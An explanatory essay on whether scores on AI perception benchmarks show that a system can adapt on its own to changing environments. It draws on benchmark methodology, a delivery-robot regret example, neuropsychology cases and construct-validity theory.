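# Whether perception benchmarks measure an AI's capacity for autonomous adaptation in changing environments

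## What perception benchmarks test and what is inferred from them

A perception benchmark is a fixed set of images, videos or sensor recordings with known answers, on which researchers score AI systems. The score measures recognition, which means working out from sensor data what is present or what state the world is in. Researchers use these scores to compare systems and track progress, and companies quote them when they release new models. People also take a near-perfect score as a sign that a system could act on its own in a changing world. Acting in such a world requires adaptation, which means changing one's behaviour after the environment changes so as still to reach the goal.

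A robot that delivers parcels in an office building and navigates by camera has to cope with changes in the building. Someone might start locking a door that used to stand open, a newly polished floor might make the wheels slip, or the management might close one lift to robots at lunchtime. A perception benchmark can measure how often the robot's vision system correctly identifies doors, people and signs in recorded images. It doesn't test whether the robot can get round a locked door to deliver a parcel, so a further argument is needed to treat a good score as evidence that it can.

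### How the tests work and what the scores mean

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, set the pattern for much of the field. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose 1,000 categories of object, collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each photograph showed. Entrants trained their systems on the labelled photographs, ran them on separate test photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden, and sent the answers to a server for scoring.

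Hiding the labels stops a system from scoring well by memorising the answers. But the test photographs came from the same kinds of website as the training photographs and had the same 1,000 labels, so the score only describes performance on similar pictures. The organisers' stated aim was also modest. They wanted programs that could label photographs and help people search for them.

The simplest score is classification accuracy, the fraction of pictures a system labels correctly. (The ImageNet contest was a little more lenient, since a system could offer several labels and the best match counted.) Every mistake lowers the score by the same amount, whether the system takes a glass door for an open corridor or confuses two breeds of dog.

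Detection is harder to score, because the system must find every object and draw a box around each one. *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, 2012), which introduced the KITTI driving benchmark, uses typical rules. A box is correct if it overlaps the true box by more than 50%, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of the system's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds.

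Suppose the test pictures from the robot's corridor contain a cleaner, a visitor and a guard, and the system returns three boxes in order of confidence. The top box fits the cleaner. The next one lands on the cleaner again, which makes it an error. The last fits the visitor, and the guard gets no box at all. Average precision takes the precision at each point in the ranking where a new person turns up, and zero for anyone the system never finds:

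(1/1 + 2/3 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.56

Mean average precision is the average of this figure over all classes of object. If the same system reaches 0.80 on doors, its mean over people and doors is 0.68. That mean alone doesn't show that the system missed a guard standing in the corridor. Benchmarks smooth the calculation in different ways, which shifts the result slightly.

More recent benchmarks use question answering. A system receives an image or video and a written question, and a program compares the system's reply with an answer key. This format suits vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

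### From ImageNet to Humanity's First Exam

In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), that result helped start the current enthusiasm for deep learning. Ten years later DeepMind released the Perception Test, which uses short videos instead of photographs. *Measuring perception in AI models* (Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 100 paid participants around the world acted out 37 scripts, mostly household scenes and simple games, in 11,609 videos averaging 23 seconds. The benchmark comes closest to a changing environment in a script where the camera films a table, turns away for a few seconds and turns back. The system has to report what has changed, and a correct sentence earns full marks. *Perception Test* (Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues, 2023) reports that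 people answered 91.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best baseline model answered 46.2% correctly.

The leading models of late 2026 do far better on easy questions, though not dependably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that most people find simple, some in text alone and some with pictures. One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and a stricter score gives credit only for consistently correct answers across repeated runs and across the variants in a family. On that score, however, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the lowest scored 80.5%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and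 letting models reason for longer helped much less there than on text and symbols.

The researchers kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026, so the error rates probably overstate how often a model would misread an ordinary corridor. The drop from about 97% to 86% still matters for a delivery robot, which passes the same door sign many times a day and sees it from a slightly different angle each time. To make the results reflect the model alone, Kelly and colleagues also excluded tools and agent software and limited the exam to single questions, so a model's answers don't affect what it sees next.

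On other visual tests the scores are much lower. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) has 85 tasks, such as counting tangled loops. The best of six models solved 9 of them, while three people averaged 96.1%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failures from 24 models by cause. Misperceiving something plainly visible accounts for 53% and faulty logic for only 5%. Another 41% come from failing to infer what the picture does not show, such as a quantity hidden behind an obstacle. So a high perception score can mean very different things depending on the test, even within the same year.

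### The inference in four steps

Getting from a high score to a robot that can work alone takes four steps, which people seldom write out:

1. A high score shows that the system recognises things outside the test.
2. Good recognition yields good action.
3. Good action in familiar conditions carries over to changed ones.
4. Adapting in tests shows that the system can operate without supervision, meaning with no human watching who could step in.

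For the delivery robot, step 1 is the inference that if it recognizes doors in the test pictures, it will recognize the doors of this building under the lighting there. This inference depends on how far accuracy falls when conditions change, and on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Step 2 is the inference that a robot that can identify a shut door will stop in front of it and choose another route. Step 3 is the inference that a robot that delivers well while the doors are open will also deliver well after someone locks one. In step 4, the building manager decides to send the robot out at night with nobody on call, because it coped with every rearranged floor in the trials.

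Any step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. For example, a robot may identify every shut door correctly and still wait in front of one until its battery runs down. Uncertainty also accumulates across the steps. If someone is 90% confident in each of the four steps, given the steps before it, the argument supports its conclusion with only about 66% confidence (0.9⁴).

### Who has drawn the inference

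Published statements usually assert one or two of the steps and leave the rest to the reader. Pătrăucean and colleagues come close to stating step 1. They argue that because models evaluated on the Perception Test are trained mostly on other data, improvement on it can "more reliably predict generalisation to real-world operation". Geiger and colleagues refer to readiness for driving in the title of their paper, but its tests measure depth, motion, position and objects in recorded data. They were cautious about that readiness because methods that ranked high on a laboratory dataset did worse than average on street scenes.

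Companies have made stronger claims. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that interprets scenes for robots, and wrote that better spatial reasoning and use of several cameras were bringing "a new level of autonomy". Part of the evidence was that success at reading pressure gauges and similar instruments rose from 23% with the previous model to 93%. A manager at Boston Dynamics, whose robot Spot photographs such instruments in factories, added that these abilities would let Spot react to real-world challenges "completely autonomously". The claim is partly justified for an inspection robot, because reading gauges is a large part of its job. However, the 93% success rate is not evidence of how Spot responds to changes in its surroundings, such as a new fence in front of a gauge.

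Graesser and Xu have a better argument about success detection, which means judging from camera images whether a task is finished. A robot that can see that it has failed can try again, which is a simple form of adaptation, so better recognition would directly improve its behaviour. Xu later conceded with Hansen, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, July 2026), that "accurate spatial reasoning is not enough", because robots must also time their decisions to the speed of the physical world. Their new model sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy. This is well above the 20% expected from guessing evenly among the levels, but the model would still often mislead a robot about its progress.

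Other firms present perception as an early stage in the development of autonomous AI. Meta's *Advancing AI systems through progress in perception, localization, and reasoning* (2025) describes a model that locates objects in three dimensions as a step towards "more intelligent and autonomous machines". Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in a speech that AI "started with perception AI", moved on to generating text and images, and was now entering an era of physical AI that can reason, plan and act (NVIDIA, 2025). NVIDIA's *CES 2025 Highlights Deck* (2025) credits early neural networks with having "solved perception", which is hard to reconcile with the failures reported in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* almost two years later.

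### Who has rejected it

The objection to this picture is much older than the benchmarks. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the phrase "first-step fallacy", and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that all work on computer intelligence lies on a continuum with true AI at the far end, so that any improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists it first among four fallacies she blames for overconfident forecasts. Her history of such forecasts goes back to 1958, when the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a simple forerunner of today's neural networks, to walk, talk, see and be conscious of its existence.

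Another of Mitchell's four fallacies applies more directly to benchmarks. Researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, and readers then take a high score as proof of the skill. Her examples are language tests on which machines had outscored people, often by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A name like "Perception Test" can likewise lead readers to take a high score as proof of perception.

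Recognizing the first-step fallacy doesn't help us predict which early successes will lead to further progress. Mitchell's examples of oversold first steps included the language model GPT-3. Five years later, language models had helped mathematicians make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kelly and colleagues mention that advance, then describe how such models fail at tasks people find simple. Early progress in language did lead to major advances, but it left gaps that few people would have predicted from the successes. The same could happen with perception, so each of the four steps needs to be checked separately.

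In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2015) explains why people are tempted to make this inference, using the example of a program that correctly labels a picture as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also say where the baby is and how to pick it up, so people assume the program can too. The programs of 2015 could do neither. The example is now dated, since the model that Graesser and Xu describe can point to objects and mark where to grasp them. But Brooks's reasoning still applies, because abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in machines. The Perception Test drew on "motor-free" screening tests for children and adults, which leave out movement. Examiners can do this because they can easily get other evidence of how a person moves and copes, but there may be no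 such evidence for a new AI system.

Some benchmark builders reject inferring broader capabilities from scores. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, states that it tests "a prerequisite for reliable visual assistance" and does not establish the reliability of a whole system. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which introduces a test of expert knowledge with some questions about diagrams, states that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

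Step 4 is also difficult because human help is easy to overlook. *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* argues that most successful AI deployments have a person somewhere in the loop, and that some companies hide this. It gives campus delivery robots as an example of hidden human involvement, but provides no figures for them. If this is right, a robot that seems to have found its own way around a locked door may have been guided by a remote operator.

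## Recognition and adaptation as separate abilities

A picture-labelling test measures no behaviour, whereas getting round a locked door takes a series of actions, each with consequences. Comparing the two requires a description that covers both. Control engineers use a simple loop for this, as do researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards.

### The loop of observation and action

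At each step t the world is in some state sₜ, which includes facts that no camera shows, such as whether someone has locked a door. The system receives an observation oₜ, for example a camera image, and takes an action aₜ. The world then yields a reward rₜ, a number for how well that step went, and moves to its next state:

sₜ → oₜ → aₜ → rₜ and sₜ₊₁

In this notation, recognition means estimating sₜ, or a label for part of it, from observations. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on everything it has observed so far, which may include its past rewards. The calculation of recognition accuracy uses neither actions nor rewards, so two robots can have identical scores and very different policies.

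Adaptation becomes visible only after a change. Suppose that at time t₀ the world starts to respond differently to the same actions. Three measurements describe how well a system copes:

- The fall in performance is the average reward before t₀ minus the reward just after it.
- The recovery time runs from t₀ until the reward is back within a stated margin of the best achievable and stays there.
- The cumulative regret is the sum over time of the best achievable reward minus the reward obtained.

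If bₜ is the best achievable reward at step t, the regret up to time T is

R(T) = Σ (bₜ − rₜ), summed from t = t₀ to t = T

Regret here is measured against a policy that knew about the change from the start. Even the best system will therefore usually have some regret when it faces a hidden change, meaning one it must discover for itself.

### Two robots at a rehung door

Suppose two delivery robots have the same vision system, and both recognise a certain office door on every trip. The door opens away from them, so they push it. A robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel and loses 0.1 for each failed attempt at the door, so both earn 1 point a trip. A carpenter then rehangs the door so that it opens towards them. The best achievable reward is still 1, because a robot informed of the change would pull the door on its first attempt.

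On every trip, one robot pushes five times without ever trying to pull, then gives up and takes the parcel home, for a reward of −0.5 and a regret of 1.5. The other robot pushes three times on its first trip, then pulls and gets through, earning 0.7. On its second trip it pushes once before pulling and earns 0.9. From the third trip on, it pulls immediately and earns the full reward of 1.

It helps to add another robot, which also tries pulling after three failed pushes but keeps no record of what worked, so it has to rediscover the answer on every trip. After 20 trips the three compare as follows:

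| Robot | Fall in performance | Recovery time | Regret | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only pushes | 1.5 | no recovery | 30 | 0 |
| Pulls and remembers | 0.3 | 2 trips | 0.4 | 20 |
| Pulls and forgets | 0.3 | no recovery | 6 | 20 |

All three robots would score the same on a perception benchmark. Many experiments report only the adaptation gap, which is the success rate in the original environment minus the success rate after a hidden change. The robot that forgets and the one that remembers have the same adaptation gap, because both deliver every parcel. But their regret differs. It stops growing at 0.4 for the robot that remembers and grows by 0.3 per trip for the one that forgets.

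Recovery time can mislead on its own. A robot that shattered a glass door on its first attempt and then worked perfectly would recover after one trip. But if breaking a door loses 100 points, that trip produces more regret than the push-only robot accumulates in 66 trips. Regret depends on what the evaluator rewards, so if failed pushes lose no points, the forgetful robot has no regret.

### Robustness, learning and repair

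A robot can also maintain its performance after a change without altering its behaviour, which is called robustness. If its tyres grip a newly polished floor as well as they gripped the carpet, it drives exactly as before and arrives on time. A robot that slips, then slows down and takes wider turns, has adapted. Both robots may end the day with similar regret, so an evaluator must record their actions as well as their rewards to tell which ability each one has.

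A robot can adapt with or without changing its weights, the numbers inside its neural network that training sets. The forgetful robot adjusts within one episode, here a single trip, while its weights stay fixed. The robot that remembers has to carry something over from one trip to the next. The software around its model could save a note that the door now opens the other way and give it to the model on the next trip, leaving the weights unchanged. The robot could instead update its weights after each failure. An update may also help with similar doors, but it can damage older skills, so that the robot starts pulling doors it should push.

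Engineers can produce the same curve by repairing the robot. Suppose the push-only robot fails all afternoon, and in the evening a technician reads the log and adds a rule for that door. The next day's deliveries succeed, so the robot appears to have recovered after 20 trips. But the company adapted, not the robot, which would fail for just as long at the next rehung door.

The word "unsupervised" causes a related confusion. Unsupervised learning means learning from data without labels, such as hours of corridor video in which nobody has marked the doors. Operating without supervision, as in step 4 of the inference, means that nobody is watching the robot. A robot may work alone at night or have an operator watching it all day, whether or not its vision system learned from labelled data. Progress in unsupervised learning therefore doesn't by itself show that a system needs less watching.

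### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

The designers' foresight is harder to rule out than a technician's repair. A programmer may have written "if pushing fails, pull" years before the carpenter arrived. The robot's regret would then be small even though it had worked nothing out. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, therefore distinguishes situations that are new to the system from those that are also new to its developers. A system that succeeds in a situation its developers never met can't be relying on a response they prepared for it.

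Chollet argues more broadly that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that skill at any one task is a poor guide to it. In people the two go together, as in Brooks's example of the labelled picture. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have the general abilities needed to learn it. A program can reach the same level without those abilities if its programmers build in knowledge of the task or supply enormous amounts of training data.

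He illustrates the second route with a lookup table that pairs situations with suitable actions. In a new situation, it uses the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still fail in any situation far from those it had stored. His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably.

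Chollet calls task scores perfectly appropriate when the specified task is all that anyone wants from the system, as with sorting photographs. But he argues that they are inadequate for a system that has to handle situations its creators did not plan for without further human help, an ability he calls flexibility. He uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers often do, to mean coping with new examples of a familiar kind, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs.

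In 2019 François Chollet thought that deep-learning systems worked much like a lookup table. He and his colleagues have since credited newer reasoning models with some ability to adapt to new tasks, in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper presents a benchmark of unfamiliar games that measures efficiency by the number of actions a player needs.

Other writers dispute how much the definition covers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. That doubt matters little here, because a delivery robot needs to adapt whether or not intelligence involves more than adaptation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects, more practically, that tests built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those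 puzzles. The same objection applies to a test built around doors, since low regret at twenty rehung doors is good evidence of how a robot will handle the next door but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a closed lift.

### Adapting with almost no recognition

If recognition and adaptation are separate abilities, there should be systems that have one and largely lack the other. In March 1948, William Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at Barnwood House Hospital in England, finished building a machine that could adapt but had little ability to recognize anything. His homeostat consisted of four connected electrical units made from Royal Air Force bomb-control equipment, each with a pivoting magnet on top. The current from each unit pushed on the magnets of the others, and the machine was stable when all four magnets stayed near the centre. If a magnet swung too far, a stepping switch changed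 that unit's electrical settings arbitrarily until the magnets settled. Ashby could reverse a connection or tie two magnets together, and the same process would restore the machine's balance.

The homeostat could detect only how far each magnet had moved. It could not distinguish a reversed wire from a pair of tied magnets, and it didn't need to. But without that information, it had to search blindly through its switch settings. Each switch had 25 positions, so the four units together had 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

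Bacteria also adapt with little perception. *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. Its receptors in effect compare the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds earlier. While the concentration is rising, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it. If an experimenter moves the food, this process, called chemotaxis, takes the bacterium to the new place, though the bacterium has no representation of where the food is or that anything has moved.

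Both systems adjust within an episode by a fixed rule, using a signal of whether conditions are getting better or worse. They can also tolerate mistakes, since a wrong turn wastes only a second of a bacterium's swimming, whereas a delivery robot that explored at random near a staircase would soon fall down it.

### Patient D.F. and optic ataxia

Evidence that recognition and action can be separated in people rests heavily on one woman, known to researchers as D.F. In 1988, at the age of 34, she nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a badly vented water heater while showering. According to *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014), she could afterwards still see colours and textures fairly well but could no longer identify objects by their shape. She couldn't tell a square block from a rectangular one. Neurologists call this condition visual form agnosia.

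*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes her best-known test. The experimenters placed an upright disc in front of her and turned a large slot in it to random angles. Her reports of the slot's angle bore little or no relation to the real one. Yet when asked to reach out and put her hand or a card through the slot, she had no difficulty, and video showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move. In a later version, she held a card and tried to match the slot's angle without reaching for it. She failed at that too, so her trouble was not just with describing the angle in words.

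Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, concluded that the brain uses one system to perceive the shape, size and orientation of objects and another to guide the hand using those properties. In the theory that followed, a ventral stream running towards the temporal lobe serves perception, and a dorsal stream running towards the parietal lobe serves action.

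Optic ataxia seemed to be the opposite condition. In 1909, the neurologist Rudolf Bálint described it in a man who reached inaccurately for objects with his right hand. *Optic ataxia as a model* explains why Bálint blamed neither the man's eyes nor his muscles. The man reached accurately with his left hand, so his brain must have located the objects, and he could accurately touch parts of his own body with his right hand. In later studies, when patients with optic ataxia tried to put a hand through a slot, they reached to the wrong place and held the hand at the wrong angle, yet they could show the correct angle by turning the wrist without reaching. Goodale (1994) compared D.F. with a patient known as R.V., who could tell irregular shapes apart but put her fingers in the wrong places when picking them up, while D.F. did the reverse.

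Later work has complicated this opposition. Whitwell and colleagues, two of whom devised the theory, report that D.F. was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card than 20 new control participants. They maintain that the gap between her action and her perception is still far larger than in anyone else. Schenk (2006), in *An allocentric rather than perceptual deficit in patient D.F*, proposed a different distinction. He found that she did well on both perceptual and motor tasks when they depended on position relative to her hand, and badly on both when they depended on position relative to other objects.

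Schenk later proposed that D.F. relied on touch. In *No dissociation between perception and action in patient DF* (2012), he used a mirror to show her an object where there was nothing to feel, and found that she opened her hand to the right width only when she could touch a real object at the end of the reach. Whitwell and colleagues reply that people who reach for something they can't touch are only pretending to grasp it, and that pretending uses the perception D.F. lacks.

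If Schenk is right, D.F. adapts like the robot that learned to pull, using the consequences of her earlier actions to make up for poor recognition. If Whitwell and colleagues are right, she has accurate visual information about shape that she doesn't report. On either account, a test based on her answers to questions would badly underestimate what her hand can do.

The evidence for the opposite pattern, impaired reaching with intact perception, is weaker. In *Rise and fall of the two visual systems theory*, Rossetti, Pisella and McIntosh (2017) point out that patients with optic ataxia mostly misreach for objects at the edge of their vision, whereas the tests that found their perception intact mostly placed objects straight ahead. When researchers tested perception at the edge, they found it impaired there too. *No double-dissociation between optic ataxia and visual agnosia* (2006) had already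 described the evidence for a clean opposition between the two disorders as insufficient.

D.F. also has some symptoms of optic ataxia. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, asked her to point at dots on a screen. She was about as accurate as nine control participants when she could look directly at the dots, but she made large errors with both hands and on both sides when she had to keep her eyes on a central cross.

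None of these tasks involves a change that the person must cope with, but a related experiment does. Healthy people reached for a target that jumped while their eyes were moving, when people don't perceive small displacements. They corrected their reach in mid-movement without noticing the jump or their correction, so they adapted to a change they could not have reported. However, when McIntosh and others tested a patient with optic ataxia on target jumps, her failures to correct her reach were closely associated with her failures to detect the jump, which suggests that the two share a cause.

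Such guidance also achieves little without recognition. In a test of memory, D.F. lost all ability to fit her grip to an object once it had been out of sight for two seconds. Rossetti and colleagues add that people with agnosia are much more disabled than people with optic ataxia, because someone who can't identify objects can't choose what to act on. One of their patients with optic ataxia became a taxi driver after his stroke. This is an argument for recognition in autonomous robots, since skilful control of an arm is of little use to a robot that can't tell a parcel from a fire extinguisher.

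### Held and Hein's kittens

The psychologist Richard Held tested whether a system can learn how to act merely by observing. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes several experiments in which he changed the relation between what people saw and what they did. In one, participants looked at their own hand through a prism that shifted the view sideways, and then marked where the corners of a square appeared to be. Those who moved the hand themselves learned to compensate for the shift, but those who kept it still or had it moved by an experimenter did not. In another, people wore prisms while moving about, and compensated if they walked but not if they sat in a wheelchair, even when they steered it themselves.

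In 1963 Held and Alan Hein applied the idea to development. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in a lit carousel, in pairs, for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other round in a carrier, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent steep drop on the other. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides.

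A follow-up tested whether the passive kittens had failed the cliff test because they were timid or walked poorly. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens passed the test with the eye they had used while walking but failed it with the other. Because the result depended on which eye was open, general timidity or poor walking can't explain the failure.

Later researchers had difficulty repeating the kitten result, and several studies of adaptation in people found no advantage for active movement, or found adaptation without any movement. One team suspected that passive kittens had paid less attention, so it gave some of them toy cars to watch and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to distinguish the two sides of the cliff without having walked. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020)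 note that these kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they were not entirely passive.

Another objection is that the cliff test measures behaviour, so it can't show what the kittens saw. The passive ones may have seen the drop but not yet learned which leg movements matched what they saw. In terms of the loop, the fault could have been in their recognition or their policy. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that seeing requires walking, but better evidence that equivalent visual input can leave two animals with different abilities to act. The attention study shows that factors other than walking can also produce this difference.

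### When an animal does not perceive the change

Biologists who study animal behaviour have good reason not to treat adaptation as independent of recognition. They can often work out which behaviour would benefit an animal most after its environment changes, but an animal that doesn't switch to that behaviour may be unable to adjust or may not have perceived the change.

Suppose a researcher trains honeybees to take sugar water from a dish on a dark grey card, then moves the sugar to a dish on a deep red card, shuffling the dishes' positions throughout. Honeybees see red very poorly, and if the cards look alike to them, they will keep visiting both. The researcher would record a long recovery time and high regret, and might conclude that bees are inflexible if they didn't know about this limit in bees' vision. Repeating the test with blue and yellow cards, which bees can tell apart, would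 correct the mistake.

No system can respond to a change that affects nothing it observes, including its rewards, because its policy receives the same inputs as before. The push-only robot might have an excellent rule for pulling doors but a camera too blurred to show that the hinges have moved. An evaluation of adaptation therefore needs a separate check that the system can detect the change. Without one, a low score doesn't show which ability is missing.

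Better recognition can also replace trial and error. A robot that saw the new hinges and inferred from them that it should pull would do so on its first trip and have zero regret, compared with 0.4 for the robot that had to find out by pushing. A system that could read the complete state of the world and plan from it would need little else to adapt. This is the best argument that recognition scores should predict adaptation, and it is strongest for visible changes. A locked door often looks the same as an unlocked one, in which case the robot has to try the handle.

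## What a recognition score can and cannot establish

When a locked door looks exactly like an unlocked one, the robot cannot see the difference, and the evaluator cannot test for it with questions about the picture. How much this matters depends on what people want to conclude from the score. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how to draw conclusions about people from their test scores, and researchers who study AI benchmarks have borrowed many of their concepts.

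### Construct validity

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what a psychologist should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main innovation in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

An employer who asks applicants to manipulate blocks wants to predict who will do the job well, and can check the prediction later by comparing scores with performance. If the scores do predict performance, the test has what Cronbach and Meehl call predictive validity. Other tests, such as a typing test for a typist, are samples of what the tester cares about, and they have content validity if the sample is fair. Construct validity matters when the tester wants to measure a quality, such as anxiety, for which nobody has a fully adequate standard of comparison. Such a quality is a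 construct, an attribute that the tester postulates and expects to show up in the scores.

In their invented example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The figure needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation could also be explained by something else, such as academic ambition. If further studies show that the scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with vocational aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

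In Cronbach and Meehl's view, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observations. An evaluator who claims that a perception benchmark measures adaptation is therefore committed to predicting, for example, that systems with higher scores will have lower regret after a hidden change. If they repeatedly don't, the evaluator has to give up the claim.

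Cronbach and Meehl also recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If pupils fail a mathematics test mostly because they misread the questions, their low scores mostly reflect poor reading. Kelly and colleagues checked for this kind of problem when they traced most wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* to errors in visual perception. Their finding is good evidence that the exam measures perception, among other things, but it is no evidence that the exam measures adaptation.

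### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's outcomes. A thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. A calendar predicts temperature fairly well but isn't a valid measure of it, because changes in temperature don't change the date.

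Under this definition, a perception score doesn't measure adaptation in robots built like the three at the rehung door. They shared a vision system, so differences in how well they adapted produced no differences in the score.

The definition is harder to apply to a single neural network that both answers questions and chooses actions. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. Research on the inner workings of such models has mostly found narrower features, such as the representation of a famous bridge or the mechanism for addition. A defender of the causal account could instead equate a capability with the behaviour itself, but this would weaken the causal claim because one kind of behaviour doesn't usually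 cause another. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network. His objection doesn't show that perception scores measure adaptation, since researchers would still have to test adaptation to find out whether the network connects the two.

### Measuring an ability and predicting it

A score can be useful without measuring the ability that people care about. It may predict the ability because both have a common cause. Larger models trained on more data might, for instance, be better at reading pictures and also better at recovering from surprises. Suppose that a model's recognition score S and its adaptation score A both depend on such a general factor G, plus influences that affect only one of them:

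S = G + E₁ and A = G + E₂

If G has a variance of 4 across models, and E₁ and E₂ are independent with a variance of 1 each, the correlation between S and A is 4/5, or 0.8. A buyer who knows nothing else about the models has good reason to pick the one with the highest recognition score.

The prediction fails in two situations. Among models with the same G, for example models of one size trained on the same data, the correlation is zero. If a company trains its model on pictures like those in the benchmark, E₁ and the score rise, but adaptation does not change. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same problem in schools, where coaching that improves pupils' test results but not their schoolwork shows that the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

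Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined statistical methods for extracting underlying capabilities from many benchmark scores, and found that the extracted "capabilities" are often proxies for model size. A method that separated size from capability predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately.

Recognition and adaptation can also be connected because recognition itself helps a system adapt, as when the robot sees new hinges and pulls the door at once. In that case the recognition score measures an ingredient of adaptation, much as an eyesight test measures an ingredient of good driving. An experimenter can test whether recognition contributes to adaptation or the two merely share a cause by improving only the vision system. If adaptation improves too, recognition was limiting it.

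Not everyone thinks that prediction is second best. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reject Borsboom's definition for AI evaluation because it leaves out how people use the scores. They distinguish claims about a construct from claims about a criterion, which is something an evaluator can measure directly. "This robot is adaptable" is a claim about a construct, while "this robot delivers 95% of its parcels after changes like these" is a claim about a criterion. A test that predicts the delivery rate is good enough for a building manager, even if nobody knows what the test measures, as long as there is evidence that it predicts the rate reliably.

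### How well AI benchmarks support their claims

*Measurement to Meaning* argues that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what a test measured. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it takes little more evidence to claim that it can solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much more to claim that it reasons like a human expert. In the paper's history of computer vision, the claims grew faster than the evidence. Benchmarks from the 1960s to the 1980s covered narrow technical tasks such as finding edges, and researchers drew equally narrow conclusions. In the 2010s, people often treated accuracy on ImageNet as a proxy for general visual ability and asked only later what it measured.

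Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) had made that criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, using a *Sesame Street* story. Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, opens a door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. The ImageNet contest had modest stated aims, but the dataset's creators had described the dataset as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". Raji and colleagues argue that no finite collection of pictures can represent visual understanding in general, particularly when its makers choose tasks by what data is easy to get and not by a theory of the ability. Their position paper relies on two cases, ImageNet and the GLUE language tests, so it couldn't show how common the fault was.

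A later review supplies some numbers. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 articles from leading conferences and narrowed them down to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. A team of 29 experts then examined how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject:

- 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
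- 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity.
- 31.2% compared their test with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

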